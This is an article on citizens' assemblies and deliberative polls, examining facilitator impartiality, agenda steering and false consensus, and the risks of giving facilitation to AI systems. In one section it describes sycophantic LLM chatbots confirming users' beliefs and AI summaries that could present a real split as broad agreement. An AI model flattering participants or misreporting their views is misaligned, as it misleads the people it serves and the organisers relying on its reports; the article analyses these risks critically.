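# What AI facilitators of citizen deliberation must avoid: lessons from citizens' assemblies

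## Citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and the jobs now given to AI

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people, balanced to resemble the wider population, who learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. A deliberative poll also starts with a random sample, but its organisers survey participants before and after a briefing and a moderated discussion, and participants make no joint recommendations. Both are mini-publics, which are deliberating bodies chosen by lot. Both rely on facilitators, who run the discussion without joining in. Facilitators manage turns, ask questions, and record and summarise what people say. Organisers have begun to give parts of that job to AI systems. An AI facilitator is any system that does part of the job, whether it drafts a text for the group or only keeps the speaking order.

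### How a citizens' assembly works

The Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss, which met in Ireland from May 2022 to January 2023, is a fairly ordinary and well-documented case. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, established it and asked it how the State could improve its response to biodiversity loss.

To select members, the organisers first wrote to 20,000 households picked at random from a national address database and asked each to nominate one adult. They received 2,130 valid applications and drew 99 members from these by stratified random selection, a lottery constrained so that the result matches census figures on gender, age and region. The members were 50 women and 49 men; 12 were aged 18 to 24, and 27 lived in Dublin. This lottery corrects only for gender, age and region. Nearly nine in ten households did not submit a valid application, and people who answer a letter about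 biodiversity may well care more about the subject than people who ignore it.

In the learning phase that followed, members heard 87 speakers, including ecologists, officials, environmental groups and nominees of eight farming organisations. They spent 12 hours and 50 minutes on presentations and just under six hours questioning the speakers. When an organisation of people who want to keep cutting turf declined to appear, the organisers gave extra time to a former turf cutter.

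Members spent the largest share of their time, 21 and a half hours, in small-group discussion at round tables, each with a facilitator and a note-taker. They compared what they had heard with their own experience, drafted questions for the speakers and suggested solutions. The assembly streamed its plenary sessions, where all the members sat together, but not the table discussions, so what members said at the tables reached the later stages mainly through the written notes.

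In *Reflections from the Chair*, her account of chairing this assembly, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026) says one of the chair's duties was to work with the secretariat, the civil servants who administer the process, to draft recommendations from summary reports of the sessions. Members then revised the drafts until they agreed on the wording. They ran out of time in November and voted to hold an unscheduled meeting in January, which 80 per cent of them attended.

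Members adopted 73 high-level recommendations by consensus, without a formal vote. They put the other 86, on particular sectors such as farming and peatlands, to a secret online ballot in which 98 per cent took part. They also settled many decisions along the way by a majority show of hands in plenary. Ní Shúilleabháin wrote of a "majority consensus" in her foreword to the final report, so "consensus" need not mean that nobody objected.

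The last step is the report. The Citizens’ Assembly (2023) launched its 159 recommendations in Dublin that April, and a committee of the Oireachtas examined them before the government replied. Such recommendations are advisory. The government supported all but 10 of these, according to Ní Shúilleabháin.

### Who does what

Ireland's prime minister nominates the chair of a citizens' assembly, who keeps order, holds a casting vote and oversees the programme of work. As chair, Ní Shúilleabháin, a science communicator and broadcaster, also invited farming groups in person, dealt with the press and presented the recommendations to politicians afterwards. She writes that the chair has a lot of power and that others in the process should keep it under review.

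The secretariat plans the meetings and drafts the final report. Under the rules of the 2023 assembly on drugs use, published on the Citizens' Assembly website, it also receives detailed and summary notes from every table and looks for recurring themes in them. Members can read the reports of each meeting. Seven outside experts also advised on the content of the biodiversity programme, and a steering group of six members commented on the draft programme before each meeting.

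Table facilitators have a narrower job. Under Involve's *Structured deliberation*, a British practitioners' standard, they explain the exercises, make sure everyone can be heard and keep the talk constructive. They answer only questions about the process and refer questions about the subject to an expert. The note-taker takes no part in the discussion, but any point left out of the notes is also missing from the drafters' material unless a member raises it again.

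### How a deliberative poll differs

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers count more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

In Fishkin's description of a deliberative poll, an advisory committee representing different points of view sets the agenda and prepares the briefing materials. Pollsters survey a random sample on the issue. The participants then read the briefing, gather (traditionally for a weekend) and talk in small groups with trained moderators, or facilitators. Each group works out questions, which competing experts and politicians answer in plenary. At the end, the participants answer the original questions again in confidential questionnaires. Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, describe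 a European poll that added another questionnaire when participants arrived.

A deliberative poll produces a table of percentages. In a South Korean poll of August 2011 on unification with the North, the share of participants who thought unification would benefit the South rose from 48 to 73 per cent, while the share who wanted South Korea to have nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34. Some polls add a control group, which does not deliberate, to estimate how far opinion would have moved without deliberation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado.

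An assembly produces joint recommendations, while a deliberative poll produces individual opinions that people give in private. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper on what group discussion does to opinion, defines deliberation as an open-minded weighing of the merits, which does not require a group to seek consensus or decide anything together. It adds that making a collective decision may change the effects of the discussion. The difference also matters for facilitators, because somebody in an assembly has to write sentences that 99 people will endorse, and the drafter's choice of words becomes part of the outcome. Nobody drafts the outcome of a deliberative poll, although whoever writes the briefing and the survey questions can influence it considerably. Assemblies can offer some of the poll's privacy by holding a secret ballot, as the Irish one did.

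### The jobs now given to AI

Nearly all current AI facilitators use a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it further on people's feedback, so that it produces more of the answers that people rate highly. A known side effect of this further training is sycophancy, a tendency to confirm what the user already believes. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper in favour of AI-assisted deliberation, cites experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made their users' attitudes more extreme and more certain. Users thought the chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and the one that disagreed was biased, although both were equally slanted. A facilitator sometimes has to put an objection to people who would rather not hear it, and a summary that members like may still misstate what they think. Separate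 experiments are needed to show whether a tendency found in one-to-one chats carries over to a system that serves a whole group.

The most ambitious job is drafting group statements, which are texts offered as a group's shared position. An AI facilitator that does this for a divided group is an AI mediator. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which turns a small group's written opinions into a statement of their common ground. Deliberation.io, a platform that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab launched in Washington, D.C., in 2025, can also generate a consensus statement. Jiaxin Pei of the project team reported in The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) that the final petitions from groups with an AI moderator were overwhelmingly positive, and took this as a sign of higher quality. Positive petitions are not necessarily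 accurate, however, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

AI systems also moderate live discussion. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) reports that four national deliberations about AI chatbots ran on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which moderates video discussions in groups of ten. Fishkin explained in Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* that the online moderator controls the queue and limits each turn to 45 seconds, which makes participation very equal. Neither function requires a language model, so a fair amount of what is called "AI-assisted" moderation can be simple scheduling. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* tests whether an online moderator of this type could reproduce some of the effects of face-to-face deliberative polls.

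Summarising contributions is closer to the work of the note-taker and the secretariat. Enríquez and colleagues expect LLMs to condense and sort thousands of comments that teams of trained facilitators would otherwise have to read.

Other software groups or selects opinions without writing anything new. On Pol.is, an online platform, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree and where they split. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, object that such tools capture votes but miss much of the reasoning behind them. A related method ranks people's own responses by the support they draw across demographic divides. Enríquez and colleagues regard finding agreement this way as safer than generating a consensus statement, because participants wrote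 the sentences they agree on. But whoever sets the ranking rule still decides which sentences most people will read.

The last job is preparing questions and briefings. Deliberation.io's AI agent writes follow-up questions for the next round of discussion, and Enríquez and colleagues describe systems that look for neglected sides of a debate and propose prompts about them. For briefings, Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, suggests plain-language summaries of technical documents, with the level of detail adjusted to each participant. He also notes that people who read different materials may argue from different facts.

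### Why organisers want AI

Cost is the most obvious reason to use AI. A deliberative poll needs trained facilitators, careful sampling, a venue and payments to participants, and Enríquez and colleagues say this is why even well-funded polls stop at a few hundred people. Citizens' assemblies typically have between 50 and 200 members. With AI, the cost of adding a participant is mostly computing, which they say has become roughly ten times cheaper each year for tasks of equal quality.

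Another advantage of AI is speed. The Habermas Machine produced its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, according to Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at the company that built it. The difference hardly matters for one group, but it adds up when thousands of groups are waiting for a text at once.

The deeper reason is scale, usually explained through Fishkin's trilemma. Fishkin argues that three democratic goals conflict with each other. These are mass participation, political equality (each voice counts the same) and deliberation (people consider the issue thoughtfully). Existing institutions tend to secure two at the expense of the third. A mass vote provides participation and equality, but most voters need not weigh the arguments. An open online forum may have many participants and real discussion, but organised or confident people dominate it. A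 deliberative poll gives its participants an equal voice and time to think, but excludes nearly everyone else. If AI facilitators could run thousands of good small-group discussions cheaply, mass participation in deliberative polls would be feasible.

That is still more a hope than a finding. Enríquez and colleagues claim only that AI can do parts of the job when organisers design the setting with care. They do not claim that organisers can already depend on it in everyday use. Scale also removes a check. Ireland's 99 members could compare a draft recommendation with what they remembered from their own tables and ask for changes. Weinberg imagines a consultation with 15,000 responses in three languages, where a summary presents a real split as broad agreement and neither the participants nor the organisers can easily tell.

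Deliberation run by people is already prone to three failures, and an AI facilitator could repeat any of them across many groups at once. The first is agenda steering, which means influencing the outcome by controlling the question, options, order, evidence or emphasis in ways participants did not authorise and could not easily contest. The second is false consensus, in which the reported agreement exceeds what participants hold on reflection and would affirm in private. The third is suppression of a minority view, in which a position or reason held by few participants is lost from the discussion, the decision or the report for some reason other than that people heard and answered it.

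## What it means for a facilitator to be impartial

A facilitator is impartial if their reason for each intervention would apply equally whichever position the intervention helped. For example, a facilitator who cuts short a rambling speech must be equally ready to do so when they agree with the speaker. This standard applies to conduct, so a facilitator who meets it can still affect the result. Even the timing of lunch may leave one argument fresher in people's minds than another.

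A facilitator does not become impartial by staying passive. If one confident member talks for half an hour and the facilitator says nothing, the others lose speaking time and the confident member's position gains an advantage. Giving everyone equal speaking time is closer to impartiality, but a facilitator can give ten people three minutes each and still ask helpful follow-up questions only of those who favour a new road.

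A facilitator can't be impartial just by balancing two sides, because many questions have more than two. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes a deliberative poll in Tanzania on how to use natural gas revenue. Participants could favour saving it, spending it on health and education, building infrastructure or paying it out in cash. A facilitator who balanced savers against spenders would have neglected the disagreements among the spenders.

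### What facilitators count as good practice

*The Unsung Heroes of a Deliberative Process* (Hardy, Fisher and Hartz-Karp, 2013) discusses facilitation at the Australian Citizens' Parliament, a national mini-public. It describes the facilitator's job as staying independent while balancing the group process, the task and the individuals. It adds that knowing this is not enough, because the work also takes social intelligence and quick wit.

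*Norms of Deliberation* (Mansbridge, Hartz-Karp and colleagues, 2006) gives a more detailed account of the norms, based on the judgements of facilitators rather than on political theory. The researchers obtained tapes of ten small-group discussions of public issues from six American organisations and recruited ten experienced facilitators from more than a hundred volunteers. The facilitators were each paid $1,000 to watch about four hours of tape and mark moments as good, very good, problematic or very problematic, terms the researchers deliberately left undefined. They then went through the tape again and wrote down their reasons for each mark, which another researcher sorted into themes. This method shows what facilitators value, but it does not measure how well the ten groups deliberated.

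The facilitators repeatedly applied two standards in their comments: a good atmosphere in the group and progress on its task. At least a third of the comments concerned progress, including practical matters such as clear instructions, good use of time and writing things on a flip chart. All ten facilitators also valued what Mansbridge and colleagues call the free flow of ideas, a frank exchange among people who feel safe enough to disagree. They welcomed emotion when it deepened the discussion but disliked it when it made people defensive.

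The facilitators rarely used the word "equality", but they wanted everyone to take part, the group to control its own process and the different views to get a fair hearing. One found it very problematic that after an hour and a half nobody had asked five of the sixteen participants for their opinion. Yet most also wanted the facilitator to keep a low profile. They objected to facilitators who editorialised, who seemed to take the proponent's role or who turned the discussion into a series of interviews, and some regarded a group that ran itself as the ideal. Mansbridge and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, because a facilitator must include everyone and keep the group on its task without intervening too much.

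The facilitators' norms also differ from early deliberative theory. Theorists such as Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen wanted participants to reason their way to a consensus on the common good. Only four of the ten facilitators named reason or rationality as an ideal, and only two spoke of the common good or the good of the whole. Six spoke of common ground, which Mansbridge and colleagues explain as broad agreement, usually by well over half the group, that falls short of unanimity. People can find common ground while their interests still conflict. One facilitator praised the search for it but thought the person running the group had begun to push too far. The researchers attribute these differences to different aims. Theorists want to know when a law produced by deliberation deserves obedience, while facilitators want the group to do its job well in a reasonable time and without too much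 unpleasantness.

These norms are not entirely neutral themselves. Most of the ten facilitators explicitly favoured consensus, and facilitators also depend on satisfied clients for their next engagement. A facilitator could therefore treat every position alike and still favour agreement itself, which would be hard on a member who wants to keep disagreeing. The sample was also narrow, since all ten were White and middle-class, nine were American and one was British, and none watched a group making a binding decision. Facilitators elsewhere might weigh the same norms differently.

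### Where process ends and content begins

Practitioners usually say that the facilitator looks after the process (who speaks, when, for how long and on which item) and the participants look after the content (what is true and what ought to happen). The distinction is useful, but it is hard to apply in several ordinary situations.

Suppose a member says a scheme would cost ten times what it really would. If the facilitator lets this pass, the mistake may decide the outcome, but correcting it puts the facilitator's authority behind one side. Involve's rule that facilitators refer questions about the subject to an expert solves most of the problem. But someone still has to notice the mistake, and a facilitator who notices only one side's mistakes is partial even if every correction is right. An impartial facilitator queries doubtful claims by the same rule, whichever side they help, and lets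 the expert answer in front of everyone.

Reopening a settled point takes time from whatever comes next, and it also gives the losing side a second chance. A facilitator can reasonably ask whether there is new information, or whether somebody missed the earlier discussion, and then leave the decision to the group. One reviewer of the recordings that Mansbridge and colleagues used objected when a group took up an issue without anyone first checking that its members agreed to. The same objection applies to a facilitator who reopens an issue, or refuses to, without asking the group.

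Asking silent members to speak may favour one side, because silence may be related to opinion. Yet this is the intervention that facilitators most readily defend as purely procedural. If the silent members mostly doubt the popular proposal, inviting them to speak will weaken it. The facilitator should still invite them, but should invite everyone who has been silent, not only those whose doubts would be convenient, and should let them decline.

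A facilitator comes closest to authorship when paraphrasing a muddled remark. The facilitators in the American study approved of clarifying questions and statements, because a group cannot use a point it has not understood. But a muddled remark usually has more than one possible meaning, and whoever restates it picks one. The facilitator can ask the speaker whether the restatement is right, but a shy speaker may accept a fluent restatement that isn't quite what they meant. One reviewer noticed a participant who suggested adding a word to a question the group was drafting and then looked to the facilitator for approval instead of to the group.

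In all these cases, the distinction between process and content determines who has the authority to decide, but decisions about process often affect the outcome too.

### The argument that no facilitation is neutral

Moore observes in *Following From the Front* that deliberative practice needs facilitation, but deliberative theory has treated it as a black box. Theorists value removing obstacles so that the better argument can prevail by its own force. But a facilitator actively sets up the discussion, guides it and cuts it short when time runs out. In the interview *Opening the black box*, Oliver Escobar, who studies facilitation, thinks it plausible that this poor fit with Habermas's theory is one reason theorists overlooked facilitators.

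A stronger claim is that a neutral facilitator is impossible. The argument starts from Moore's point that a group with limited time needs somebody to start, guide and end its discussion. The second premise is that doing so shapes which topics come up, who speaks and how the issues look, as Li, Ziwoya and colleagues (2013) note in *Are They Doing What They Are Supposed to Do?*, a study of facilitators' talk at the Australian Citizens' Parliament. They also warn that an overly directive facilitator is likely to exclude participants, and that whether facilitators at such events follow their own guidelines is largely a matter of speculation. The remaining premises are that what people hear affects what they conclude, and that a facilitator who holds back leaves the same choices to the quickest talkers. If all this is right, every way of running a discussion favours some results over others.

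In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested whether what people hear from a moderator changes their conclusions. The subjects were 107 students on a politics course at Yale University, who did not know they were part of a study. In 24 groups of four to six, they discussed whether the course should require three short papers or one short and one long one, and then which of two exam arrangements to adopt. They voted by secret ballot after each discussion, and the results were binding on the whole class. Each group had a moderator who read out three scripted statements. Each moderator was randomly assigned a script that was either neutral or argued for one of the options. Those who argued for an option also nodded and shook their heads at suitable moments.

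In the groups with a neutral moderator, 17 per cent voted for the less popular writing requirement. Its share was about 20 points higher in groups where the moderator argued for it. In the exam discussion, 94 per cent of students in the neutral groups voted for the popular option, and that share was about 20 points lower where the moderator argued for the unpopular one. Moderators who argued for an option that was already popular had less effect, partly because there were few votes left to win. The exact sizes of these effects are less certain than they look, because Spada and Vreeland did not adjust for students being in groups. Members of a group hear the same moderator and one another, so 107 students in 24 groups provide less information than 107 separate people would.

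The scripts contained nothing misleading and drew on information the professor had given the whole class. A moderator can therefore steer a group with accurate statements by choosing only those that favour one option.

However, the experiment is limited as evidence that all facilitation is partial, because the moderators who moved votes were advocates. A lesser-known result is more relevant. Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned some groups a rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone speaks twice, with a time limit on each turn. In the writing discussion, this rule raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator said. It had no significant effect in the exam discussion, possibly because hardly anyone there held the minority opinion initially. One result out of two is limited evidence, but it suggests that a purely procedural rule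 can change a vote.

### How far influence can be limited

The usual reply to the argument is that influence comes in degrees, and organisers can limit it, disclose it and make it correctable. Two national experiments, one in São Tomé and Príncipe and one in Tanzania, suggest how much the limits matter.

*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) studied a consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe on the country's economic priorities. The organisers drew the moderators at random from civil society leaders and public officials, and randomly assigned some of them to more than one group, so the researchers could separate a moderator's effect from the peculiarities of a single group. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between moderators explained more than a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own. The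 researchers did not record the moderators' preferences until a week after the event, so the groups could in principle have influenced the moderators. This would explain the result only if the same moderators were both very influential and very easily swayed.

Sandefur and colleagues designed their Tanzanian poll with this result in mind. They trained and supervised the facilitators, told them to encourage people to speak and forbade them to express any opinion. The groups, of about fifteen, did not try to reach agreement, and participants gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires. Facilitators and participants were matched at random. After the discussions, participants' opinions bore almost no relation to what their facilitator had thought beforehand: a one-unit difference in the facilitator's view went with a 0.023-unit difference in the participants' views, with a standard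 error of 0.026. Opinions after the discussions also did not differ significantly between groups. This finding is broader, because the effects of a facilitator's pace or manner would also have shown up as differences between groups, unless something else in the group cancelled them.

In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues also examined how facilitators and note-takers reported the discussions, and concluded that the reports did not reflect the facilitators' own opinions. But one of the two coefficients is −0.349 and statistically significant, which means that the reports it covers leaned away from the facilitator's opinion. The paper's text and table disagree on whether facilitators or note-takers wrote those reports. Whoever wrote them may have been trying too hard to be fair. The reports could not distort the participants' own answers, which came from private questionnaires.

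Spada and Vreeland cite another null result, an experiment by Farrar and colleagues in which moderators expressed no views. Groups with active moderators did not reach reliably different opinions from groups with passive ones. On this evidence, moderators have large effects when they argue a case or are free to promote one, but small effects when they keep their opinions to themselves and participants answer in private. Crediting any single safeguard would be rash, because the Tanzanian poll used several at once and also differed from the consultation in São Tomé in other ways.

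Other remedies are easy to adopt. Spada and Vreeland suggest warning participants that a moderator may influence them, finding out beforehand whether moderators have a stake in the result, and pairing moderators who hold opposing views. Some of the facilitators in the American study wanted the ground rules and the group's questions posted where everyone could see. Participants who can see the rules can propose changes to them. Disclosure and complaints procedures also help, but only with influence that somebody has noticed.

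The argument against neutrality is right that every facilitator has some effect, but this does not mean that all facilitators are equally biased. Organisers can investigate how much effect a particular facilitator has and whether participants could have resisted it.

### The facilitator-swap test

A general test of impartiality is therefore whether the outcome would differ if another competent facilitator, or none, had run the same group. "Outcome" here means the group's recommendations, its members' private opinions and the report of what they said. No group can repeat a discussion without remembering the first, so researchers randomly assign similar groups to different facilitators and compare the results. If 70 per cent of one facilitator's groups back a proposal, compared with 50 per cent of similar groups under other facilitators, and there are enough groups to rule out chance, the facilitator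 explains part of the difference.

The comparison with no facilitator is harder to interpret, because a group left alone is not a neutral baseline and its most confident members may dominate it. It is still necessary, because it can expose habits that all trained facilitators share, which swapping one facilitator for another would not reveal. For example, Spada and Vreeland note that group discussion in laboratory experiments without moderators tends to push people towards more extreme opinions, whereas deliberative polls, which have moderators, do not show this. They suggest that professional moderators, many of them trained in conflict resolution, may prefer agreement and unintentionally hold polarisation back.

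A difference in outcomes does not prove misconduct, because one facilitator may have drawn out a serious objection that another missed, and the group may have been right to change its mind. To judge the case, someone has to find the intervention that made the difference and ask whether the facilitator would have done the same for the opposite position. Similar outcomes do not rule out bias either, since every facilitator may have worked from the same slanted briefing or badly worded ballot, which are the organisers' responsibility.

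The test applies to machines as well as people. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a Finnish study that comes close to it. The study compared three formats in a mini-public of 671 participants, modelled on a deliberative poll: face-to-face discussion with human moderators, online discussion with human moderators, and online discussion with automated moderation. The comparison between the two online formats is the informative one, because a difference between the automated and face-to-face groups could come from the video link as easily as from the moderator.

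### One system at every table

When an assembly employs many human facilitators, some of their quirks cancel out. Some facilitators let arguments run on while others hurry people along, and some slightly favor the plan under discussion while others dislike it. Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning moderators at random partly for this reason. An AI facilitator is usually the same system at every table, so its habits recur at all of them.

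Facilitators' quirks affect the overall result more when they are correlated across tables. Suppose each facilitator shifts support for a proposal at their own table by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ, and the shifts at any two tables have a correlation of ρ. The average shift across *n* tables then has a standard deviation of σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*). Take σ to be 5 percentage points and *n* to be 100. If the facilitators' quirks are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average shift is typically about half a point, which hardly matters. If a single system shifts every table by the same amount (ρ = 1), the average shift is typically 5 points, and adding more tables does not reduce it.

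Real cases lie in between. Human facilitators who trained together share some habits, and even a correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the typical shift to about 1.7 points. An AI system may also behave differently from table to table, depending on what people say to it. Using several AI systems would restore some of the cancelling, but less if their developers trained them in similar ways.

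Using the same AI system at every table also has advantages. Organisers can test it on many practice discussions before the event, and a single correction applies to every table. But they have to find the fault first, and comparing the tables will not reveal it if the system biases every discussion in the same direction. To detect a shared bias, someone has to run comparable tables with human facilitators, a different system or no facilitator.

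## Agenda steering in assemblies run by people

Agenda steering means influencing an outcome by controlling the agenda in a way that participants did not authorise and could not easily contest. It can be unintentional. If an option might have won and members had no chance to object to its removal, an organiser who drops it because the afternoon is running late steers the group as much as one who drops it to please a minister.

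Every group needs some framing to start, so influence alone does not amount to steering. Suppose a council asks residents where a new cycle lane should go, which assumes that there will be one. This framing is legitimate if the council admits the assumption and residents can answer that they would rather have no lane. It becomes steering if the organisers quietly leave that answer off the ballot.

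Participants agree to some framing by taking part. A parliament is entitled to choose the subject on which it wants advice, and somebody who accepts an invitation to discuss drugs policy has accepted the published question. In Ireland, as Ní Shúilleabháin explains, parliament commissions an assembly and then stays out of the assembly's decisions. But members have not agreed in advance to every later choice of speakers, options and voting rules, which organisers often make while members are busy with the subject.

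Two national assemblies are documented well enough to trace such choices from the question to the ballot. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports what a group of 30 social scientists observed there. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use met from April to October 2023 and published its voting figures.

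### The question

The French government asked about 150 randomly chosen citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The prime minister left the detailed agenda to a governance committee with members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities, plus two seats that citizens filled in rotation. The committee set up groups on housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work, all of which concern energy demand. Energy supply, including the role of nuclear power, went largely undiscussed, although a block of measures on decentralised energy production did reach the final vote. Giraudet and colleagues regard this choice of topics as perhaps the committee's most important intervention. It plausibly affected the outcome, but the effect is unmeasured because nobody can know what a sixth group on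 electricity supply would have proposed.

The Irish parliament asked how the State could reduce the harm that illicit drugs cause. The organisers interpreted this question as excluding therapeutic uses. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Draft Ballot Paper 9*, the assembly neither deliberated nor took a position on medicinal cannabis or psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms. At the fifth meeting, somebody asked about magic mushrooms as a treatment for addiction and depression, and a researcher described her own study of psilocybin for cocaine addiction (Citizens' Assembly, 2024). Members could therefore hear a little about therapeutic benefits but had no opportunity to make recommendations based on them.

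In its *Statement on the Citizens’ Assembly* (2023), Crainn, a group that campaigns for cannabis reform, argued that the terms of reference had prevented a full debate, and said that members and the secretariat had noticed this too. It also pointed out that a parliamentary committee had examined drug use in 2022 under broader terms. In their draft ballot, the organisers offered members a vote on forwarding the submissions about therapeutic uses to parliament. They openly admitted the gap by doing so, but did not give members a chance to discuss those uses.

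Balanced reading material cannot correct a biased question. In June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought together nearly 3,000 people in nineteen American cities for "Our Budget, Our Economy", a day of discussion about putting the federal budget on a sustainable path. It developed the reading material with more than thirty liberal and conservative national organisations. Participants' questionnaires listed six ways to cut the deficit, including higher taxes on the rich, lower military spending and slower growth in social security and Medicare. Participants could reject all six because they thought the deficit was not an urgent problem or because they wanted to cut it by other means. AmericaSpeaks seated people at random at more than 300 tables, so comparing tables can show how far people at the same table persuaded one another, but not how the question affected them, because every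 table discussed the same one.

### The evidence and speakers

The French governance committee chose most of the speakers itself. Giraudet and colleagues found that it did not always explain its criteria or distinguish academic experts from advocates. Several times, citizens asked for a particular speaker and the committee did not follow up. Speakers on the same topic took turns but could not challenge each other's evidence, so citizens had to find the weak points themselves. The observers also saw advisers push for some measures and dismiss others, and one of the committee's co-chairs speak as an expert. Some citizens complained. Facilitators intervened to make sure the citizens' views prevailed, but not consistently.

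Speakers had a great deal of influence. Of the 65 citizens who answered a survey at the final voting session, 92 per cent named the outside experts among their most important sources. Yet citizens attributed only a limited number of new measures to the experts and organisers, and Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the steering bodies did not impair the citizens' creativity. The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion because fewer than half of the participants answered it, and those who did could not know what uninvited speakers would have suggested.

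The measures themselves are better evidence, and they suggest that experts did not control the outcome. Those on buildings and European farm policy closely followed expert opinion, but the proposals to lower the motorway speed limit and regulate the food industry differed noticeably from what most experts had suggested. The citizens also went beyond the government's request by proposing to make ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, a crime.

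Ireland's drugs assembly heard from 130 contributors, and its fourth meeting included both Crainn and the Cannabis Risk Alliance. Even so, a member complained at the final meeting that she and others had to vote on topics after receiving incomplete or biased information about them. Hot Press (2023), a magazine that openly favoured reform, reproduced Crainn's footage of the complaint and reported that the room applauded. The organisers wrote in the final report of the Citizens' Assembly (2024) that members consistently gave excellent feedback on balance and fairness. These accounts are compatible, since members can approve of the proceedings as a whole and still lack the information they need for a particular vote.

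### The order of topics

Organisers can rarely find out what effect a different order of topics would have had, but one deliberative poll randomised the order. In March 2002, about 130 residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut spent a weekend discussing the future of the local airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned eight small groups to start with the airport and eight to start with revenue sharing (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, 2010). Participants answered the same questions before the event, after the first topic, and at the end, when everyone had discussed both.

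The researchers used a scale from −1 to 1 to compare support for voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing with support for full local control. Halfway through, the groups that had discussed revenue sharing had moved 0.313 towards sharing, while those that had discussed the airport had hardly moved (−0.012). (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels, but the surrounding text makes clear which groups moved.) During the rest of the weekend, the airport-first groups moved 0.318 towards sharing, and the other groups moved another 0.090.

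The order of topics would have made a large difference to a decision taken at the halfway point. By the end the difference was much smaller. Total movement was about 0.40 for the groups that began with revenue sharing and 0.31 for those that began with the airport. This remaining gap may be chance, because Farrar and colleagues designed the experiment to isolate the effect of discussion, not of order. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about deciding before people have discussed a topic than about the order of topics.

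Opinions on the airport moved less. The groups that discussed it first moved 0.168 towards ending the passenger service, compared with 0.085 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The area's main newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Participants also answered factual questions about the airport better at the start. Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion has more effect on less familiar issues. If they are right, control over an agenda is most powerful on obscure technical questions, where participants have the fewest settled opinions.

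The order of votes can change the outcome even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a third of a group ranks three plans A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the chair first puts A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If the chair first puts B against C, B wins and then loses to A. A chair who knows everyone's rankings can make any of the three plans win by choosing which two the group votes on first.

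Manipulating the order of votes fails when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Some option then beats or ties with every other in a head-to-head vote. Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single such line. On revenue sharing, this share rose from 52 to 80 per cent over the weekend. In each half of the weekend, it rose by 21 points among the groups then discussing revenue sharing. It rose by only 7 points in the first half among the groups that were discussing the airport first. Discussing an issue before voting on it therefore seems to make it harder to manipulate the result through the order of votes.

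The Irish organisers put their most disputed question first. In the running order of the Citizens' Assembly (2023), the ballot on drug possession comes straight after the explanation of the voting method and before Ballot 1, so members had no practice on an easier question. The possession ballot had three stages, with the results announced between them. *Citizens' Assembly On Drug Use Vote For Health-Led Approach To All Drugs* (Keegan, 2023) reports that before voting began, some members had called the process undemocratic and managed. The chair, Paul Reid, told them to ignore commentary from outside the room and focus on the matter at hand.

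### The options

The French citizens wrote their own measures, which gave the organisers less control than a fixed list would have. But President Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter" and wanted texts ready to implement. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the citizens' ideas, technical advisers assessed them and lawyers rewrote them as law. The citizens then worked on the rewritten versions. Near the end they could also suggest amendments, and any amendment with 20 supporters went to a vote. Citizens could therefore challenge a lawyer's wording, but a legal text can narrow a proposal in ways a lay reader may miss.

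The best evidence that citizens could resist the organisers concerns the carbon tax. A planned increase in the tax had helped set off the Yellow Vests protests of 2018, and the committee intended to create a group to discuss the tax. In the first session, 72 of the 136 citizens who answered a survey supported an increase. In the second, a few citizens angrily interrupted a plenary debate between economists and said they were not there to make up for the government's failures. Nobody raised the issue again. In the final session, 57 per cent of voters backed a five-year moratorium before any discussion of an increase, while 28 per cent opposed it.

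Giraudet and colleagues count this as an exercise of the citizens' independence. That is fair with respect to the committee, which lost control of an item it had wanted to discuss. But members can steer one another too. Without a vote, a few of them removed an option that just over half of the survey's respondents had recently supported. The later vote suggests that most members had come to accept the removal, although by then they had gone months without hearing the case for the tax.

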